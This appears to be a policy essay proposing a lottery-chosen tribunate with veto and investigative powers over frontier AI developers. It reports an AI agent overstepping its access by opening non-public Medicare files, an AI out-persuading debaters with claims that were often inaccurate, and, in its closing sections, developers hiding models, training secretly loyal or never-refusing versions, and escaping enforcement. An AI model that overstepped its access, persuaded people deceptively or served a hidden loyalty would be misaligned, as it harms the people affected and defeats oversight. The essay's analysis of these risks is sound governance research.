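People would have a much stronger reason to steer a panel if it had binding power, and they could do so without anyone lying, by choosing which experts testify. Suppose that of 100 qualified experts, 60 think a model is safe to release and 40 do not. If a lottery picks five of them to testify, all five will favour release about 7 percent of the time. An organiser who picks the witnesses can get that result every time.

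Staff write the briefing papers, decide the order of speakers and draft the conclusions, and members who serve short terms have little time to learn what the staff left out. In Anthropic's exercise, the company and its partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, wrote the opening statements, removed some of the public's statements and turned the rest into principles that a model could learn from. These steps were reasonable, but each gave the organisers influence over the result.

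Opposing advocates are the oldest remedy, and they served Cambridge well because each side had a reason to point out what the other had omitted. But a developer could spend far more on its case than its critics, so the public would have to pay for an opposing advocate with the same access to documents. Two advocates can also make a dispute look evenly balanced when 95 percent of experts agree, so a panel should hear what share of the profession holds each view.

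From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology ran consensus conferences, at which about fifteen laypeople spent two weekends studying a subject, wrote their own questions and helped choose the experts who answered them. After the first conference, on genetic engineering, parliament excluded research on genetically modified animals from a public funding programme. Letting panels help choose the experts makes it harder for staff to control the argument, but people new to a subject may pick whoever is famous or speaks well. They would do better to choose some experts after hearing from advocates on both sides, when they know what is in dispute.

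Neither remedy reveals what a developer has hidden. The panel needs the power to compel documents and testimony to uncover it, with penalties for withholding them. It would also need help using that power, since a company could bury one important test result among a million pages. Independent auditors could search the records and rerun the tests. The panel should choose these auditors and receive their reports directly, because auditors who depend on developers for future work may be reluctant to offend them. The same goes for evaluators placed inside AI companies, who would need the right to speak to the panel without the companies' approval.

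Another approach is to ask laypeople only about acceptable risk and fairness. *Random selection and technological decision making* (2002) argues that choices about technology always involve social values, which is a reason for citizens to take part. Suppose auditors estimate that a model has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100 chance each year of helping someone kill 1,000 people, an average of 0.1 to 10 deaths a year. Expertise cannot determine whether the model's benefits are worth that, or whether it is fair for people who never use the model to share the danger.

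The division of labour between auditors and panel is hard to make complete. If the auditors reported only a middle estimate of 1 in 1,000, the panel would consider one death a year without knowing that it might be ten. Someone also has to decide which dangers to estimate. A Cambridge board that asked only about accidents would have learned nothing about bioterrorism, even if its experts answered well.

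If a tribunate could have only two of these remedies, it should choose its own auditors and the power to compel disclosure of documents, because the others mostly help a panel judge what it has already been shown.

### Advisers made of software

AI could do much to narrow the knowledge gap. A tribune could ask a chatbot to explain a technical report at any hour, as many times as necessary, without embarrassment. The chatbot could also search more documents than 51 people would have time to read. But it would not have access to information that a developer had withheld, and that same developer might have built the chatbot.

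*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues that first appeared in June 2026, makes this more worrying. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or a leading AI model, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

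The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI's lead was 5.6 points over the winners of an online persuasion tournament, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 8.2 over ordinary members of the public. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised an extra 21 pence per person and canvassers an extra 7 pence.

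Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The AI's lead disappeared only when it had to roughly match a debater's message length and speed, writing about 50 words every 92 seconds instead of nearly 300 at once. Under those limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

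Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was wrong (a correlation of 0.05).

AI also converted 48 percent of the people who initially opposed its position, compared with between 24 and 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. If 40 of 51 tribunes opposed a model's release and each had one such conversation with an AI that argued for it, 19 would change their minds at that rate, leaving 30 in favour and 21 against. Human persuaders would convert between 10 and 14, leaving a majority opposed.

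Real tribunes would probably be harder to persuade. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to one persuader about an ordinary policy question, with nobody there to rebut the persuader, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade. Tribunes would hear both sides for weeks and talk to one another. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. But a tribune who voted a week after a conversation would have had much less time for the effect to fade.

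A tribunate could therefore let AI explain and search but not recommend a decision. Short, slow replies would remove much of the AI's persuasive advantage, although participants in the experiment also felt they had learned less from the slower AI. Buying the AI from a rival developer would help when the dispute concerned one company, but not when every developer wanted the same veto to fail. Running the model on the tribunate's own computers would be safer, since its maker could not quietly change it during a case. Public auditors could also give the model the same safety report twice, once under its maker's name and once under a competitor's, and see whether it found the same faults.

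## What could a tribunate do to a frontier AI developer?

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have proposed a tribunate for AI that would exclude the wealthy or the people who control AI, although Prinz and Westphal have suggested one for climate policy. Several people have proposed bodies chosen by lottery, and a few want these bodies' decisions to bind companies. The closest to a tribunate is the Global AI Assembly in *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, a plan from One Project, an organisation co-founded by the software entrepreneur Justin Rosenstein. Citizens chosen by lot would set binding goals and red lines for AI, and an expert body would turn these into technical standards. Governments would do most of the enforcing, for example by controlling the supply of chips.

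France's climate convention of 2019–20 could only advise, though One Project calls its recommendations binding, and the government weakened or dropped many of its proposals. British campaigners want to avoid that outcome. According to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), a coalition that marched past AI companies' London offices in February asked the government to "back binding Citizens’ Assemblies on AI and implement their decisions". Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* puts the crowd at about 300 and notes that climate and economic campaigners have made similar demands with little success.

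Carvalho would instead choose some legislators and minor officials by lot. He argues that governments have to provide services efficiently and balance citizens' competing interests. AI could make it easier to provide services, but a small elite connected to AI makes balancing those interests much harder. He therefore thinks a country could accept losing some expertise in return for legislators who owe nothing to that elite.

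Other plans give citizens a smaller role. AIRA, a proposed global authority with members chosen by lot, would recommend regulations to companies. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a People's AI Constitution Council, because developers now write the documents that guide their models' behaviour.

None of these plans explains how a body like McCormick's could stop a particular training run or sale, so this section has to extrapolate from powers that he and other theorists designed for laws and officials. Nobody has tried using those powers this way.

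### Five decisions

McCormick's tribunes could veto acts of government but not a company's decision, so a new law would have to forbid certain steps until the developer had notified the tribunate and waited. American merger law already does this, requiring companies planning a large merger to notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. The US Senate campaign plan *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026) mentions another precedent, the public utility commissions that can veto power companies' major decisions.

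In the United States, an ordinary statute creating a tribunate chosen by lottery might be unconstitutional, because the Constitution specifies who may appoint people with significant federal power and does not provide for a lottery. McCormick avoids this problem by proposing a constitutional amendment. Congress could also leave the formal decision to a regulator and give the tribunes a right to demand that the regulator make a decision.

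The start of a large training run is the easiest step for tribunes to detect and stop, because training needs thousands of chips in known places. The EU's AI Act already makes developers notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's threshold. But the tribunes would have to rely on forecasts, because nobody can test a model before it exists. A 30-day delay would also cost the developer about $42 million if it left 29,000 chips idle at $2 an hour each. A referendum would be too slow for a single run, which might finish in 100 days, but it could set a general rule, such as a limit on training size until developers met a security standard.

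**Using a model internally.** A developer can use a new model for research or trading for months before any customer sees it. The tribunes cannot veto a use they don't know about, so investigation matters most here. The law would have to require developers to register each model that passes a specified capability test, keep records of its use and open those records to the tribunate's auditors. California already requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not let officials forbid that use.

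Tribunes who wanted to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights would have to act beforehand, because anyone could then copy the weights and the developer couldn't recall them. If customers use the model only through the developer's own computers, a regulator can order the company to switch it off later, so the release could go ahead while an investigation continued.

A company whose release was blocked could also keep using the model itself while everyone else waited, so a veto meant to limit the power of the people who control AI might increase that power. The tribunate should therefore be able to restrict internal use of any model whose release it blocks.

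**Granting unrestricted access.** Some staff, partners and officials can use versions of a model without the usual restrictions. When Anthropic offered its most capable model to about 50 partners in April 2026, a tribunate could have demanded the list of partners and the reasons for choosing them. Considering a veto on each grant would take too much time. It would be better for the law to require two approvers and a log entry for each grant, with prosecution for secret ones. The tribunes could also ask for wider access. In her interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have the best AI systems too, so that the executive branch is not alone in having them.

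**Selling to the military or police.** The government and the company make this decision together, so it comes closest to what McCormick had in mind. One Project reports that the US Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to remove safety restrictions, but that the department accepted nearly identical terms from a competitor. A tribunate could have questioned both sides in public about what the terms allowed.

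The tribunate should not automatically support the company's restrictions. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, warn that a government that buys frontier AI also takes on the developer's rules, which shifts authority away from elected officials. A referendum could set terms for both the government and the developer, such as a ban on using AI to search everyone's messages without a warrant. The tribunes would leave individual operations to commanders and courts.

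Prosecution would work much the same way for all five decisions. The tribunes could refer a developer that had lied to them or ignored a veto to an ordinary court, which would decide guilt. The penalty would need to be large. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in every 26 minutes. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for the same company.

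### A year's delay and an 84-day silence

The one-year delay that McCormick's veto imposes is a very long time in AI. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimate that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year. If a veto stopped one developer completely, a rival outside the tribunate's reach could go from tasks that take a person two working days to tasks that take more than three working weeks.

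This is close to the worst case. A veto on release would not stop the developer's own research, and an eightfold gain in task length is not an eightfold gain in power. Progress may also slow. If the doubling time were seven months, the rival would gain only about threefold in a year. Even on these milder assumptions, a one-year veto on training would put a country that imposed it alone at a serious disadvantage.

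At a four-month doubling time, rivals would gain about 19 percent during a 30-day delay, compared with 67 percent during a 90-day one. Thirty days could be enough for a lay body to decide, if auditors had already tested the model. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes an imaginary British assembly of 100 people that spends 60 hours on the risks of AI persuasion, over six full days and four evenings. Full-time tribunes could fit those hours into about eight working days, and they would already be in office, so nobody would have to organise a lottery first. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues for standing assemblies partly because election calendars are too slow for AI.

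A tribunate's power to decide quickly would be of little use if it learned of incidents late. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, opened non-public files from Australia's Medicare scheme. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later. At the same doubling rate, task length grows by about 60 percent in that time. A tribunate that waited for companies or governments to disclose incidents could be investigating one model while the developer was already using the next.

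Some of those 84 days may have passed before OpenAI noticed the incident, and a reporting deadline usually starts only when the company knows. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but its definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an incident in which an agent read health files might not qualify. At a 2026 discussion of AI agents that had escaped their controls, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting.

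A tribunate would also need sources outside the companies. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes that members of the public report problems with AI systems already in use, so that someone can look for patterns. Such reports might show that a chatbot was giving thousands of people the same dangerous advice. But they would not have uncovered the Medicare incident, which only the scheme's own technicians or OpenAI could see. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that AI can produce a million well-written submissions, more than any agency could read. So the tribunate could check a random sample of reports in person before treating their volume as evidence.

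### Who checks developers now?

Frontier developers already face several checks, but ordinary citizens hold none of them.

| Check | Who holds it | Does it bind? | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes, for models on the European market | Demanding documents, testing models, restricting or recalling them, fines |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | State officials, with outside auditors in Illinois | Yes, as each law takes effect | Safety plans and incident reports, plus audits in Illinois |
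| Executive order of June 2026 | National Security Agency | No | Up to 30 days' early access to certain models |
| White House accord of September 2026 | The six companies that signed it | No | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Evaluators inside companies | Outside experts whom a company admits | No | Watching and testing from within |
| Boards and trusts | Directors and trustees | Yes, under company law | Replacing executives, stopping projects |

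The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. But the Act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, and largely excludes research done before a model reaches the market. The Commission's officials also have career interests, and companies with billions at stake lobby them.

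The state laws mostly require developers to publish and report information. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. President Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators may learn more than any regulator, but the companies could end their access.

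Trusts have stronger formal powers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors, and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's. But the trustees are a small group that the public did not elect, and legal authority may not be enough. OpenAI's board had full legal authority when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023, yet it agreed to reinstate him after most of the company's staff threatened to leave.

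Stanger describes another proposal from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Developers would submit models to an industry-funded standards body for testing, and models would eventually have to pass before release in the United States. She prefers this to case-by-case decisions by the White House but doubts that companies can create their own overseer. She cites Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the rules on speech without consulting or warning the board.

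The Abdul for Senate plan would go further and have the public elect or appoint a majority of directors at every frontier developer. These directors could stop any project without waiting for a report. But elections favour prominent candidates, and a president could appoint friends of the company. Public directors would also have to run the business, which might lead them to equate its interests with the public's.

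Unlike any of these bodies, a tribunate could act without permission from a company or a government, and its members would have no careers in either. The EU could try a modest version without a veto. Under the AI Act, a panel of scientific experts can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. A panel chosen by lot could have the same right, and the Commission could be required to respond within 30 days, either by acting or by publishing its reasons for not acting. This would add an independent check while leaving the Commission its lawyers and its power to fine.

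Taiwan's experience suggests that such a panel could influence a government quickly. Stanger reports that in 2024 the government used a text-message lottery to recruit 447 people to discuss deepfake investment scams online. Support for making platforms reveal how their algorithms work fell by 27.5 points after participants weighed the drawbacks, while nearly nine in ten backed a duty to detect and label AI-generated content. Within months the government had put some of the participants' concerns into law. But the government had chosen the topic and wanted the advice, and a tribunate would have to work even when its advice was unwelcome.

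### Hard cases

A developer might hide a model. Records of chip and electricity use would show that it was running a large computation, but not what the computation was for. Staff are the best source, and the law could reward them, as American securities regulators do by paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of large penalties. If 1,000 employees knew about a hidden model and each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be over 99 percent. If AI did most of the work and only 20 people knew, the chance would be less than 10 percent. The tribunate would need its own access to the computers before the number of people who knew fell that low.

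A tribunate would have less power over foreign developers. An American tribunate could question OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while a Belgian one could at most keep their models off the Belgian market. One Project thinks the democracies that control the chip supply could agree on rules without China, and compares its assembly to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency's record is mixed, since North Korea expelled its inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

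Fortune (2023) published an early call for a global assembly on AI regulation, and Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* makes a similar case. A global assembly could only advise unless governments were willing to withhold chips. Carvalho thinks slowing AI development at all would be unwise and nearly impossible. A national tribunate could avoid much of this problem by concentrating on decisions where delay gives foreign rivals little advantage, such as who gets unrestricted access to a model or what the police may do with it.

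A government that depends on a developer may protect it by classifying the records or ordering the company to do what the tribunes had forbidden. Letting all 51 tribunes read secrets would be risky. If each had a 1 percent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 40 percent. A panel of five would reduce that to about 5 percent, but Machiavelli warned that a few will do the will of a few. A new panel could be drawn for each case. The tribunate should also be free to announce that officials had refused it access, and to start impeachment proceedings against them. If Congress also sided with the government, the impeachment would fail, and the tribunes might be able to do no more than announce the refusal.

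The tribunes could also make people less safe. Suppose a developer finds that its model helps users make a pathogen and wants to restrict the model at once, but the tribunes block the change because they suspect it is an excuse to favour large customers. The law should prevent this by letting the tribunate veto only steps that expand what a model can do or who can use it. A developer could then always pause a training run, fix a security flaw or switch a model off.

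Some safety measures do concentrate power, however. Restricting a model to 50 partners protects the public from misuse but also gives those partners an advantage. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests a sensible division of work. Citizens would set limits on emergency action in advance and review officials' conduct afterwards, while experts diagnosed the problem and officials chose the response. Restrictions could take effect immediately but lapse after 60 days unless the tribunes renewed them.

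A tribunate would find it hardest to check a developer that no longer needs to obey. Fines work on a company that needs banks and customers, and court orders work if police will enforce them. If the company's AI systems could earn its income, run its data centres and defend them, it could ignore both. One Project proposes combining several kinds of enforcement, from chip controls to public shareholdings, so that the failure of any one would not leave the developer unchecked. That helps only while the developer still has to buy chips from someone else or its shareholders' votes still count. A tribunate would have to use its powers before the developer escaped those constraints, when the danger was still hard to prove.

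### Could AI systems refuse?

When Octavius forbade the clerk to read out the land bill in 133 BC, the veto worked because the clerk obeyed. AI may soon do the work of many such clerks. Some soldiers and officials would refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and in their study of AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers build AI systems to do the same.

Anthropic has adopted part of the idea. Its constitution for Claude models tells them not to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Frazier considers such documents very effective, and points out that Anthropic's recent models are arguably the best aligned it has released. That comparison is only with Anthropic's earlier models, and does not show that the recent ones would resist a determined developer. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company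 says some specialised models do not fully fit it.

An AI system could probably recognise an order to stuff ballot boxes. A valid veto from a tribunate would be harder to recognise, because the system would have to check that the veto was real, that it covered the task and that no court had overturned it. Digital signatures could show that a veto was real. Each of the 51 tribunes would sign with a secret key, and a veto would count only if it had at least 26 signatures and appeared on a public register, so a forger would have to steal 26 keys.

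It takes judgement to decide what a veto covers, such as whether a ban on releasing a model also stops an AI agent from preparing a version for one foreign customer. Lawfare has published a proposal for frontier developers to set up internal courts, whose rulings would gradually clarify how models should read ambiguous rules. That might work for questions about rude jokes or medical advice, but in a dispute with the tribunate, the judges would be ruling on their own employer. A public court should decide those disputes, and the developer should have to train its models on the ruling.

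If the president declared a veto void before any court had ruled, an AI system could not tell whether the veto was still valid by checking a signature. The safest rule for a few acts that are hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, would be to stop until a court decided, but the system should carry on with most other work. If AI systems handled 10 million government tasks a day and wrongly refused one in 100,000, there would be 100 wrongful refusals a day, some of which might delay a pension or an ambulance.

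The developer also controls what the system sees, and could cut it off from the register, show it a false copy or train a version that never refuses. Auditors would have to test for secret loyalties and confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. Stanger notes that Apple's Private Cloud Compute already lets outsiders verify what software its servers run without exposing users' data. Hadshar thinks audits for secret loyalties are useful but narrow, and might sometimes only change which group is more likely to take power. For example, a company might pass every audit of the models it sells to the army and keep an unaudited one for itself.
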